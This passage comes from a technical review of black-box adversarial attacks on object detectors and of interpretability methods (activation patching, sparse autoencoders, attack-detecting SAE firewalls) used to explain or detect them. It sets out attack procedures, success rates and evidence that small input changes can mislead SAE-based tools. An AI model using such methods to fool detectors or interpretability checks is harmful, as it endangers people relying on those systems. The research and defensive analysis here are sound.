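Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, from the same group, later dropped that assumption. Their attack, BlackCAtt, computes a map with ReX or D-RISE and extracts an MSPS from it. D-RISE doesn't produce such sets, so they apply ReX's extraction step to its map. BlackCAtt then splits the set at the edge of the box and attacks three regions: the part outside the box, the part inside it, and the whole set. It perturbs each region at several strengths, queries the detector and keeps the best result. A refinement step then weakens the noise to see whether the attack still succeeds.

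One of the two versions, the blended version, adds a second ReX map to the first. The second map uses "no detection" as its target, so it marks the regions least associated with the object. BlackCAtt adds pixels to the attack in order of their rank in the original map. During refinement, it ranks them by the sum of the two maps and tries keeping only the highest-ranked ones, starting with the top 1%.

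The mixture-of-Gaussians version needs only one map. It selects between 3 and 15 peaks in the map and places a bell-shaped bump on each. The strength of the perturbation at pixel position u is

P(u) = Σ α_i · exp(−‖u − p_i‖² / 2σ_i²)

where p_i is the position of a peak, α_i is its height in the map and σ_i sets its width. The attacked image is x + δ ⊙ P, where δ is random noise. At a distance of σ from an isolated peak, the noise has 61% of its full strength, and at 2σ it has 14%. In the published pseudocode, nothing cuts the bumps off at the edge of the MSPS, so some of the noise can fall on pixels outside it.

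Both versions of BlackCAtt need only the detector's boxes and labels. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested them on COCO images with exactly one detection, using the smallest YOLOv11 model, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, and RT-DETR. They compared BlackCAtt with random noise, applied either to the whole image or to a band around the edge of the box. With LPIPS limited to 0.05, whole-image noise removed 0.3% of YOLO's detections and noise in the band removed 10%. The blended version of BlackCAtt removed 28%, and the mixture version with D-RISE maps removed 33%.

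The D-RISE result doesn't quite fit a causal account of the attack. Navaratnarajah and colleagues say that D-RISE maps aren't strictly causal, yet these maps worked best overall for removing detections on two of the three detectors. Both kinds of map go through ReX's extraction step, so the pixels are sufficient either way, but ranking them by causal responsibility doesn't seem essential.

### Sets that cross the edge of the box

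Navaratnarajah and colleagues measure how much of each set lies inside the box:

FIN = |MSPS ∩ box| / |MSPS|

A set of 2,000 pixels with 1,700 inside the box has a FIN of 0.85. For YOLO, about 62% of the sets in 5,437 images had a FIN below 1, meaning that some of their pixels lay outside the box. The share for RT-DETR was 63%. The published percentages for Faster R-CNN add up to about 106%, so its reported share of 75% is unreliable. Converted to counts, those percentages total 560 images, although the table gives 530. If 560 is the true total, the share is about 70%.

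These figures show that the assumption in the 2023 paper was wrong as a general rule, but they understate how closely the sets are tied to the object. An MSPS counts as crossing the edge even if only one of its pixels lies outside the box. The published FIN values for YOLO, weighted by the number of images, average about 0.86 overall and 0.94 for detections with a confidence above 0.91. So most of the pixels in a typical set are inside the box, especially when confidence is high.

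Some of the pixels outside the box may be a by-product of the method. ReX gives every pixel in a rectangle the same responsibility, and stops dividing a rectangle if all four pieces score equally. A rectangle that straddles the edge of the box can therefore bring background into the set. Other outside pixels may matter because they show where the object ends. A coat is easier to find against pale pavement, and a detector can use that contrast without having learned that pedestrians tend to be near pavements.

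Navaratnarajah and colleagues also cite the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the set and the box. It doesn't rise with confidence, and they take this as a sign that detectors keep relying on context. However, the coefficient is low whenever the set is much smaller than the box. A set of 500 pixels entirely inside the woman's 9,600-pixel box would have a coefficient of only 0.10.

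Changing the pixels gives better evidence. In a preliminary test, Navaratnarajah and colleagues blurred, shifted, recoloured or added noise to one part of the set, with a single query and no refinement. On YOLO, such changes removed 7.8% of detections when made inside the box and 3.3% when made outside it. Changes outside the box also caused other errors. For example, shifting a few pixels outside a car's box in one photograph made YOLO wrongly detect a bench.

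Pixels outside the box affect some detections, though less often than pixels inside. Successful changes outside covered about 950 pixels on average, compared with about 3,000 inside. The outside part of a set is usually much smaller, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that outside pixels are more influential.

Some of the removed detections had low confidence to begin with. The paper's main example is a cake that the detector misses when the researchers blur a few pixels outside its box. The detector's confidence in the cake was only 0.273, so if the threshold were 0.25, a drop of less than 0.03 would be enough to remove the detection. Navaratnarajah and colleagues say that the difference between pixels inside and outside the box remains when they control for confidence.

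The results for the other detectors are less clear. The paper gives removal rates for RT-DETR of 0.10% inside the box and 0.07% outside. But the average areas printed beside these rates match the supplementary results for Faster R-CNN, so the rates may belong to that detector.

### Restricting other attacks to the causal pixels

BlackCAtt can also limit where other attacks search. Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran three black-box attacks that use confidence scores, first over the whole image and then only on pixels in the MSPS, with up to 3,500 iterations each. The table shows success rates on YOLO in per cent, written as unrestricted → restricted.

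| Attack | Remove a detection | Change its label | Add a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7 → 24.0 | 5.4 → 1.3 | 79.2 → 70.4 |
| Parallel Rectangle Flip | 17.7 → 11.2 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 55.6 → 56.4 |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9 → 64.1 | 5.6 → 3.2 | 88.2 → 73.7 |

When Square Attack removed a detection, it changed an average of 98.7% of the colour values without the restriction and 7.2% with it. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an attack confined to a small region can't change the rest of the image. More interestingly, the restricted attack still succeeded 87% as often as the unrestricted one.

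However, the restricted attack could change each value by more, because both versions had the same L2 limit, which appears to be a root-mean-square change of 4 levels over the whole image. Under that limit, an attack can change nearly every value by about 4 levels, or 7.2% of them by about 15. So concentrating the same L2 change on the MSPS worked almost as well as spreading it over the image.

The average also seems to cover only successful attacks, since the paper gives no average change where the success rate is zero. The two averages may therefore come from different images, and the restricted attack may succeed more often on easy ones.

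Sparse-RS provides a cleaner comparison because both versions changed 0.5% of the values and differed only in where they could search. Restricting the search to the MSPS lowered the average LPIPS from 0.241 to 0.065, so the changes were much less visible. It also lowered the success rate by 12.8 percentage points, which means that on at least 12.8% of the images, the unrestricted version removed the detection and the restricted version did not. Luck in the random search may explain some of these cases, but the pixels outside the MSPS were probably useful to the attacker too.

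RT-DETR was harder to attack. Square Attack removed 8.1% of its detections without the restriction and 4.7% with it. The restriction made little difference to Sparse-RS, which removed 18.0% without it and 17.1% with it.

Finding an MSPS takes about 2,125 model calls per image. The restricted version of Sparse-RS then needed another 268 calls on average to remove a detection, while the unrestricted version needed 432 in total, so the restricted attack used more than five times as many calls. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse the MSPS for other goals, but the reported averages for pursuing all three goals on the same image still add up to about 3,200 calls with the restriction and 1,500 without it.

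The paper also reports a small experiment on 200 images with several detections and describes the results as similar. The methods ranked in a similar order, but the success rates were far lower. Square Attack removed 4.4% of detections without the restriction and 4.2% with it, while Sparse-RS removed 13.0% and 13.1%. A BlackCAtt version of the sparse attack did best, at 16.0%, compared with 58.2% on images with one detection. Street scenes usually contain many objects, so the main results probably overstate how well these attacks would work on a car's camera.

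### Are the attacks "fully explainable"?

Navaratnarajah and colleagues call their attacks fully explainable because changing a cause may change its effect, but the word "may" makes this hard to test. Restricted Square Attack changed pixels in the MSPS in every image and removed the detection in 24%. The explanation fits the other 76% equally well, so it doesn't predict when an attack will succeed. The paper does offer a partial predictor, since successful attacks generally needed larger changes when the detector was more confident and more of the MSPS lay inside the box.

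ReX hides everything outside the set to show that the set is enough for the detection, but the attack changes the set while everything else stays visible. In the four-pixel image, {a, b} is an MSPS, but changing a and b leaves the box in place because c alone is enough to produce it. To remove the box, the attacker has to change c and at least one of a and b.

More generally, the attacker must disrupt every sufficient set. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), which Navaratnarajah and colleagues cite, established a formal link of this kind, known as hitting-set duality. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a collection, as {a, c} does with {a, b} and {c}. The link requires a strong kind of explanation, a set of pixels that guarantees the output whatever values the other pixels take. Any successful attack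 must therefore change at least one pixel in every such set.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that a sufficient pixel set matches the strong, logic-based kind of explanation if it holds for all possible values of the other pixels. An MSPS from ReX is weaker, because ReX tests it with only one masking value. The paper calls a classifier monotonic if revealing more pixels never undoes a classification. In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set overlaps every set whose removal would change the output. In other classifiers, a set that is sufficient under one masking value may share no pixels with such a set, so an attack could succeed without changing any of its pixels.

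Real networks are probably not monotonic. When Chockler and colleagues restored pixels in PASCAL VOC images in order of responsibility, ResNet-50's average confidence during the restoration was about 22% higher than on the complete images, so some of the pixels restored last must have lowered it.

ReX can also compute sets of pixels that are necessary as well as sufficient, so removing them from the full image changes the output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls these sets complete explanations and says they are generally larger than an MSPS. Navaratnarajah and colleagues expect complete explanations to make BlackCAtt more successful. These sets would also be a better basis for explaining the attack, because they come closer to what it needs to change.

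Another difficulty is that masked images look nothing like the training photographs. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, acknowledges that almost all its masked images are out of distribution. If a detector reports a person when shown only a foot surrounded by black, the sharp border may have contributed. *3D ReX* (2025), which applies the method to brain scans, says the choice of a meaningful mask is open to debate. Repeating the extraction with blur, noise and a plain colour would show how much of the pixel set depends on that choice. The attacks are less open to this objection because they alter photographs that are otherwise intact.

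Navaratnarajah and colleagues also report no attacks on random regions of the same size as the MSPS, which would be an important control. The closest comparison is noise in a band around the box, which BlackCAtt clearly beat. But the band has a different shape and covers different parts of the object, and BlackCAtt also tries three regions per image and keeps the best result. On YOLO, about 86% of the average set lies inside the box, so any region that is mostly on the object might do fairly well. A fair control would use random regions with the same number of pixels, the same share inside the box and a similar degree of clustering, and allow the same number of attempts. Square Attack's 24% success rate on causal pixels would strongly support the causal account if it removed only 5% of detections when restricted to these random regions, but would be weak evidence for that account if it removed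 23%.

Even with that control, an MSPS would show which pixels the detector relies on but not how it uses them. Suppose the woman's set consists of her shoes and a strip of pavement, and noise on the strip removes her box. The detector might use the pavement as context, or the contrast between shoe and pavement as an edge. Or the noise might produce a large activation that corrupts features elsewhere in her box. All three would give the same pixel set and the same successful attack but call for different repairs. More varied training scenes might help if the cause is context, but would probably do little about very large activations.

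Researchers who favour black-box methods reasonably reply that outsiders often can't get more access. Chockler and colleagues note that many networks are proprietary, particularly in healthcare, which rules out analysing their internal layers. Petsiuk and colleagues defend D-RISE on similar grounds, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers can access hidden layers. An outside auditor who can only submit images to a pedestrian detector could still use BlackCAtt to discover that it depends partly on the pavement, and report this to the manufacturer.

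This is a good reason to develop such methods, but it doesn't make their explanations complete. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also say that understanding why attacks work would help developers analyse them and fine-tune their models, and developers can access the internal layers. The three detectors in the experiments also have public weights, so anyone could check what the pixels in an MSPS do inside the network.

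## Following a perturbation through the detector's internal activations

To learn what a perturbed strip of pavement does inside the network, developers can start by running the detector on the clean photograph and the attacked one, saving the activations from every layer, and comparing them. They will find many differences, because a perturbation that changes the output usually changes many activations along the way. To find out which differences made the bounding box disappear, the developers have to alter the activations directly.

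### Comparing clean and attacked feature maps

*DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive web tool for making such comparisons. Users pick a COCO photograph and see Faster R-CNN's internal maps side by side, with and without a perturbation from projected gradient descent. This version of Faster R-CNN has a feature pyramid, which produces five maps at different scales, from P2 (finest) to P6 (coarsest). For each scale, the proposal stage computes an objectness map and an anchor-delta map, which holds corrections to the anchors' positions and shapes. At most 1,000 proposals go on to the final head, which outputs at most 100 boxes.

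Vellaichamy and colleagues examine one photograph for each of three errors. In a photograph of a kite, the attacked detector reports many objects in empty parts of the sky. The difference is already visible in P2, before the proposal stage, where the clean image produces bright areas only around the kite and the attacked image produces bright spots all over the sky. The objectness map for P2 shows a similar scatter, consistent with the false boxes.

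In an attacked photograph of a train, the detector still identifies the train but puts the box in the wrong place. The P2 maps for the clean and attacked images look much alike. The first clear difference that Vellaichamy and colleagues describe is in the proposal stage, in the anchor-delta map for P6. Its bright region is horizontal for the clean image, like the train, and tilted for the attacked one.

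An attack on a photograph of a bear leaves the box in place but changes the label to "dog". The P6 objectness maps for the clean and attacked images are very similar, and both show one large object in the centre. The maps differ at the finest scale, P2, where the bear's nose is much dimmer for the attacked image.

The train example is weak evidence that false objects and wrong labels begin in the backbone and shifted boxes in the proposal stage. Vellaichamy and colleagues looked at features from P2 and then at anchor corrections from P6, so they changed both the stage and the pyramid level. The P6 features may have differed before the proposal stage used them. P2 also isn't an earlier step than P6, since a feature pyramid usually builds its coarse maps first and adds them into the finer ones.

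Comparing maps by eye is also unreliable. In the bear example, the paper first describes the saliency maps as emphasising the lower half of the face in both images, with less weight on the eyes after the attack. It then cites the same maps as evidence that the lower half lost emphasis. None of the three photographs shows an object that the detector misses, so they don't directly show what happens in the case of the woman at the kerb.

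In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) trained T-shirt patches to hide people from several detectors at once, then counted the candidate boxes for each class with and without a patch. The number of "person" candidates fell sharply, as expected, since the loss rewarded lower person scores. But the number of candidates for some other classes rose, and the detectors reported a teddy bear, an apple and a potted plant. The patches therefore did more than lower the detectors' confidence that an object was present.

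Tan and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM heat maps for 288 photographs before and after adding a patch. Between 61% and 68% of the area within the person's box changed, and they conclude that the patches severely disturb the person's features. But they computed the heat maps with VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so the maps don't show what happened in any of the detectors under attack. They also give no figure for a plain patch, which would also change the map by covering part of the person.

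The size of the change in the heat maps doesn't predict the damage well. On YOLOv2, the patches that changed more of the area did less harm. Accuracy was 13% with the patch that changed 61% of the area, 28% with the one that changed 65%, and 60% with the one that changed 68%.

Another approach uses distillation, which usually means training one network to imitate another. In *Towards interpreting vulnerability of object detection models via adversarial distillation*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues use it to study why detectors are vulnerable. Any explanation drawn from an imitation must also be checked in the original detector.

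### Why a visible difference may not be a cause

Suppose the head computes a person score from two channels:

score = 0.1 × A + 2 × B

An attack lowers channel A from 9 to 4 and channel B from 1.0 to 0.6. The change in B lowers the score more, by 0.8 compared with 0.5 for A. A would still stand out more in a picture of the differences, because it fell by 5 and B by only 0.4. If A's weight were zero, its change would have no effect on the score. A real feature map has hundreds of channels, and a picture that reduces them to one brightness per cell could easily hide the change in B.

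A difference in activations can also be a by-product of the attack. Once the backbone's output changes, nearly everything computed from it changes too, including activations that have no influence on the woman's box. Random noise also changes activations, yet it did far less damage to DETR than an optimised perturbation of the same size. Comparing the attacked maps with maps from a noisy image would at least rule out the changes that any disturbance produces, but neither *DetectorDetective* nor *DOEPatch* includes that comparison.

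*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that observing activations can show what information is present in a network, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is an intervention of this kind. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts for a language model. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying one activation from the first run into the second tests whether that activation is enough to shift the answer towards "Paris".

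For a detector, the two inputs are the clean and attacked photographs. They differ only by the perturbation, which makes them an unusually good pair, because patching is most informative when the inputs differ in a controlled way (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The experimenter also has to choose which activations to copy and a single number to measure the result. For the missing woman, a reasonable measure is the highest person score among candidates whose IoU with her original box is at least 0.5, recorded before the confidence threshold and NMS are applied.

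Call this number m. The share of the damage that a patch repairs is

repair = (m_patched − m_attacked) / (m_clean − m_attacked)

The woman's score was 0.71 on the clean photograph and 0.19 on the attacked one, a drop of 0.52. If copying a dozen channels raises it to 0.58, that recovers 0.39 of the drop, so the repair is 0.39 / 0.52, or 75%. The repair exceeds 100% if the patched score is higher than the clean score, and it is negative if the patched score is lower than the attacked score.

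Copying all the clean backbone maps into the attacked run would bring the box back whatever the mechanism, so it wouldn't identify the faulty stage. In Faster R-CNN, the final head has two inputs, the proposals and the features inside them, and replacing only one of them is more informative. The experimenter can pass the attacked photograph through the backbone but give the head the proposals from the clean run, or keep the attacked proposals and give the head clean features.

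| Copied from the clean run | Left as in the attacked run | Likely meaning if the box returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Features that the head reads | The proposal stage lost the woman, and the head could still have recognised her |
| Features that the head reads | Proposals | A usable proposal survived, and the damage was in the features for classification |
| A few backbone channels | All other backbone channels | The fault lies in a specific part of the backbone |
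| A few activations in the head | Backbone and proposals | The fault becomes decisive in the head |

If neither the clean proposals alone nor the clean features alone make the detector find her again, the attack damaged both, and either kind of damage was enough to lose her. If each alone is enough to recover her, two smaller problems probably combined. For example, the best proposal may have been slightly displaced and the features slightly weakened, and it took both to push the score below the threshold.

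A fault in the head is the hardest to recognise. Suppose restoring the clean proposals or any small group of backbone channels doesn't help, but restoring 20 activations inside the head does. The perturbation may have slightly changed most of the backbone's channels, and the head's weighted sums may have added those small changes into a large one. A search for a single broken feature in the backbone would then fail, even though every change came from there.

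Copying also has side effects. If an experimenter restores only the cells around the woman, the border between clean and attacked features may resemble an edge that no photograph would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists such unnatural internal states among the main risks of patching, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. Copying the same number of unrelated channels, with the same border, would show whether the border affects the result.

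Patching activations one at a time is slow because each test needs another forward pass, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes for robot-control models. If each of the 8,400 cells in a one-stage detector's final maps holds 256 numbers, there are 2.15 million activations to test. At 100 forward passes per second, that would take about six hours for a single photograph.

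Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives its cost as two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate for one activation a is usually

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_attacked) × ∂m/∂a

If a channel fell from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.02, restoring it should raise the score by about 0.04. This estimate is more useful than the gradient alone because it accounts for how much the attack changed the channel. But it assumes that the network responds linearly between the two values, which is doubtful for attacks that need ten steps to do most of their damage. A sensible procedure would use the estimates to choose a few hundred activations and then patch those directly.

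Researchers have applied patching to other vision systems. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a method for image models that inserts the internal representation of one image region into a neutral picture to measure what that region contributes. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues found small subnetworks in vision models that recognise particular concepts, and editing these subnetworks changed the models' predictions and made the models more robust. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have patched activations inside an object detector or trained a sparse autoencoder on one.

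### Sparse autoencoders for images

Patching a dozen channels may bring the woman back without showing what those channels represent. A single channel often responds to several unrelated patterns, perhaps because of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

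h ≈ b + Σ f_i · d_i

Here h is the list of activations in one cell, b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how strongly the feature is active. Most of the f_i are zero. For a cell near the woman's feet, the sum might be 1.8 times a "shoe" feature plus 0.6 times a "pale pavement" feature. An experimenter could then subtract the pavement part and see whether her score changes.

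SAEs are practical for convolutional networks, including the kind that many detectors use as backbones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained them on an image classifier, using activations sampled at ten grid positions in each ImageNet photograph. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained them on two transformer models, CLIP and DINOv2, and treated each feature as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

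*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) ran such tests on an aircraft classifier. Suppressing a feature, or blurring the image regions that activated it, showed how much it contributed to the class scores. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but others mixed different patterns, and their locations were coarse.

Coarse location would be a bigger problem in a detector. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the image regions where it is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this can fail when the feature depends on pixels elsewhere. Because receptive fields are so large, a feature active in a cell on the woman's coat might depend on a crossing half the picture away.

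### Suppressing a patch-related feature in a robot

The closest thing to a causal test of an adversarial patch comes from robot control. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They trained one patch for each of two models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, to push the robot's movements away from the correct ones, and tested the patches on ten simulated tasks.

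They trained an SAE on runs without any patch. Then they switched the patch on and off during ten other runs and chose the feature whose activity followed the patch most consistently. A separate linear classifier, called a probe, estimates from the model's activations whether a patch is present. When the probe detects one, the defence subtracts part of the chosen feature:

h′ = h − λ · f · d

Setting λ = 1 would remove the feature completely. The main experiments used values between 0.2 and 0.3, chosen on separate runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks the robot completed. In the middle rows for each model, the patch appeared for 3 or 10 intervals of ten frames each.

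| Model and patch | No defence | Suppress when detected | Suppress always |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no patch | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| π0.5, 3 intervals | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
| π0.5, 10 intervals | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| π0.5, always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| SmolVLA, 3 intervals | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| SmolVLA, 10 intervals | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| SmolVLA, always visible | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

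At best, the defence raised π0.5's success rate against the trained patch from 26.0% to 32.4%. Without a patch, π0.5 completed 54.4% of the tasks, so the defence recovered less than a quarter of the drop. Each figure in the main experiments comes from 500 attempts. If these are independent, chance alone could easily produce differences of two or three points, so the other three gains under intermittent attack, of between 1.0 and 2.4 points, may be noise.

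Still, Horiba and colleagues did more than compare feature maps. They changed the feature and measured the robot's behaviour. With ten intervals on π0.5, they also suppressed randomly chosen features in the same way, a control that many such studies lack. Some of these suppressions also improved the success rate, but by less than suppressing the selected feature did, and others lowered it. So the choice of feature seems to matter, though part of the benefit may not be specific to the selected feature.

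When the patch was visible all the time, suppressing the feature didn't help either model. The patch may do most of its damage through other features. Another possible reason is that suppression itself does harm, which could cancel any benefit in a run where the patch never goes away. Applying it constantly to π0.5 without any patch lowered the success rate by 19 points, presumably because the feature also contributes to normal behaviour. The results can't separate these two explanations. Horiba and colleagues don't report testing whether the robot fails when the feature's value from an attacked run is written into a clean one. Such a failure would clearly show that the feature is part of the cause.

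The probe's results are similarly ambiguous, because it may be responding to dense texture rather than to whatever makes the trained patch harmful. In a separate test, it flagged every frame with the trained patch and every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% with a black one.

The effect was larger with a different patch. Horiba and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a robot gripper into the camera image, without any training against the model. With ten intervals, this lowered the success rate of π0.5 to 4.4%, and the defence raised it to 33.6%. The defence can evidently undo a large part of some failures. But the gripper picture looks like a task-relevant object, so it may work through a very different mechanism from an optimised pattern.

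### SAE features that only signal an attack

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a system that detects attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The researchers compared the features' activity on 800 clean images and 100 attacked ones, and kept the 256 features whose activity increased most on the attacked images. SAEgis counts how many of these are active in a new image and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, set so that about 2% of clean images would exceed it.

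The full version of SAEgis combines SAEs at three layers. Its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, averaged 97.3 out of 100 when the test images came from the same dataset as the examples used to choose the features. It averaged 94.4 when the datasets differed, such as everyday photographs and medical images. A simpler method that compared the model's raw activations scored 98.0 on the same dataset and 82.2 on different ones, so the SAE features were most useful on unfamiliar kinds of images.

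Detection of unfamiliar attacks also depended on the layer. On one dataset, the researchers chose features using an older attack and tested them on a newer one. An SAE in the first layer of the vision encoder detected 91 of 100 attacked images, while one at the point where visual information enters the language model detected only 35. The two attacks activated many of the same features in the first layer but fewer later on, which suggests that they leave similar fine texture in the image but affect the deeper layers differently.

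SAEgis doesn't show that any of the 256 features causes a wrong answer, because the researchers never changed them. A feature might be excellent for detecting attacks because it responds to fine texture they leave in the image, yet have no influence on the model's description. To test whether the features cause errors, researchers could suppress them and see whether the correct description returns.

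SAEgis needed at least 128 features to detect attacks reliably, whereas Horiba and colleagues suppressed only one. If an attack on a detector also spreads its effects over many features, restoring them one at a time might have almost no effect, even if restoring them all together would bring the box back.

### What makes patching harder in a detector

To test whether a language model favors "Paris" or "Rome", an experimenter can compare two scores. A detector can have thousands of candidate boxes, and the one that represents the woman can change from run to run. In DETR, one query might detect her in the clean photograph and another after patching. An experimenter who followed only the original query would then wrongly record a failure. The measure suggested above therefore takes the highest score among all well-placed candidates.

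The same difficulty arises when an experimenter copies activations from the clean run into the attacked one. In Faster R-CNN, the 40th proposal on the clean photograph might cover the woman's legs and the 40th on the attacked photograph might cover a parked car. Copying the head's activations by proposal number would put leg features into the car's box. The experimenter has to match the proposals by their position in the image first, or give both runs the same list of proposals. A shared list makes the head easier to study but removes any fault in the proposal stage, which then needs a separate experiment.

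Detectors also use feature maps at several scales. The woman may have good candidates on two or three of the maps, and restoring one can leave the others damaged. With five maps, there are 31 combinations to restore, before choosing channels. The result also depends on whether the experimenter copies the maps before or after the neck mixes them, because restoring one map before mixing partly repairs its neighbours.

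Hard thresholds can make a small repair look complete or a useful one look worthless. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, raising the woman's score from 0.19 to 0.26 brings her box back, though it repairs only 13% of the damage. Raising it to 0.24 repairs 10% but doesn't bring the box back. Reporting only whether the box returned would make these nearly equal repairs look like opposite results. The limit of 1,000 proposals has a similar effect, since a restored proposal may still rank too low to reach the head.

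NMS complicates this further because it makes one person's box depend on another's. Suppose patching raises the woman's score to 0.60, but the attack has also moved the box of the man beside her until it mostly covers her. If his box scores 0.70 and overlaps hers enough, NMS will delete hers. The final output will then contain only the man's box, even though patching repaired her features. Recording scores before NMS and boxes after it would show that her score recovered before NMS deleted her box.

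The experiment is still possible, and most of the difficulties are in choosing what to measure. But code written for language models or image classifiers must be changed to work on a detector, and a careless adaptation could produce a clear but wrong result.

### Can small input changes mislead the tools?

An SAE that explains attacks has to remain accurate on attacked inputs, and experiments on language models give reason to doubt that it would. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the replacement or addition of a single token (a word or part of a word) that would most disturb the SAE's features. In most settings they could manipulate the features without much effect on the model's own activations. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the features of two unrelated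 texts. Someone who looked only at the SAE would conclude that the model now represented the texts as similar, although its activations had hardly changed.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) make a more formal version of this argument in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study interpretable replacement networks, such as SAEs, which stand in for part of a model so that people can read its features. In tests on five families of language models, they replaced words in sentences with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For the SAE on GPT-2, one synonym reduced the average index to 0.37, so about 11 of the 20 features remained. After another model rephrased the sentence, the index was 0.13, or about 5 of the 20. The SAE on Gemma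 2 2B was more stable and had an index of 0.78 after one synonym.

Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification, which proves a limit for every input in a defined set instead of testing examples. For an SAE, they look for the smallest δ they can prove in

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the set

No activation differs from its reconstruction by more than δ. On GPT-2, the limits were loose, especially in later layers. Further training designed for verification tightened the limit by about 90% at one layer. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay active.

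This doesn't necessarily mean the SAE is wrong. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-synonym changes, so some changes in its features may accurately reflect changes in the model, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. This matters even more for an attacked detector, whose features should change because it by definition behaves differently on two nearly identical images. The danger is that the SAE shows changes that didn't happen in the detector, or misses the ones that stopped it from detecting the woman.

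An SAE can also show little change when a model's behaviour has changed considerably. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on strongly blurred images from 65% to as much as 75%. They then used SAEs to measure how similar the features of clean and blurred images were, and found almost the same similarities as in the original classifier. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the improvement doesn't depend on fundamentally different features. The SAEs may also have missed the relevant change, because they were trained on only one late layer. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, the experiment used ordinary blur and noise, so it doesn't show how SAEs behave under an optimised attack.

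A detector's developers could check for such failures before relying on an SAE by splitting each activation into the part that the SAE reconstructs and the remainder, then copying each part separately from the clean run into the attacked one. If the woman's box returned only when they copied the remainder, the SAE's features would not capture the mechanism, however convincing their names were. SAEgis is mildly reassuring because its reconstruction error was about the same on clean and attacked images, though an error of the same size could still contain the small change that makes the attack work.

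Plain activation patching avoids this problem because it copies the detector's own activations rather than using a replacement network. It can therefore show that a group of channels caused the box to disappear even if nobody knows what those channels represent.

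## Theories of why small perturbations work, applied to detectors

A patching experiment might show that the loss of a dozen channels made the woman's box disappear, but it wouldn't show why training produced channels that a 2-level change in the pixels could disrupt. Researchers have proposed several general answers, and three are specific enough to apply to detectors. One is that networks are nearly linear, so many tiny changes add up. Another is that networks rely on patterns in the data that are real but fragile. A more recent one is that networks store more features than they have room for, so the features interfere. The main experiments behind all three used image classifiers or toy models.

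### Many small changes in a nearly linear network

At first, researchers suspected that adversarial perturbations worked because deep networks were extremely non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the attacker can move each input by at most ε, the largest possible change comes from moving every input by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight:

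change in score = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, weights of size 0.05 and a limit of 2/255, the score shifts by about 3.9. Many detectors turn such a sum into a confidence score with the logistic function. If the woman's 0.71 came from a sum like this one, lowering the sum by 3.9 would reduce her score to about 0.05.

The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the possible shift grows with their number. If the weights stayed the same size, four times as many inputs would allow four times the shift. Training might produce smaller weights when there are more inputs, but even if the weights halved, the shift would still double.

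This account suggests an attack that needs very little computation because it takes only a single step along the sign of the gradient. For a linear model, that step is the best one possible within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the attack also works on deep networks. On handwritten digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images and a deep network misclassified 89.4%. The budget was large, a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of the attacked images.

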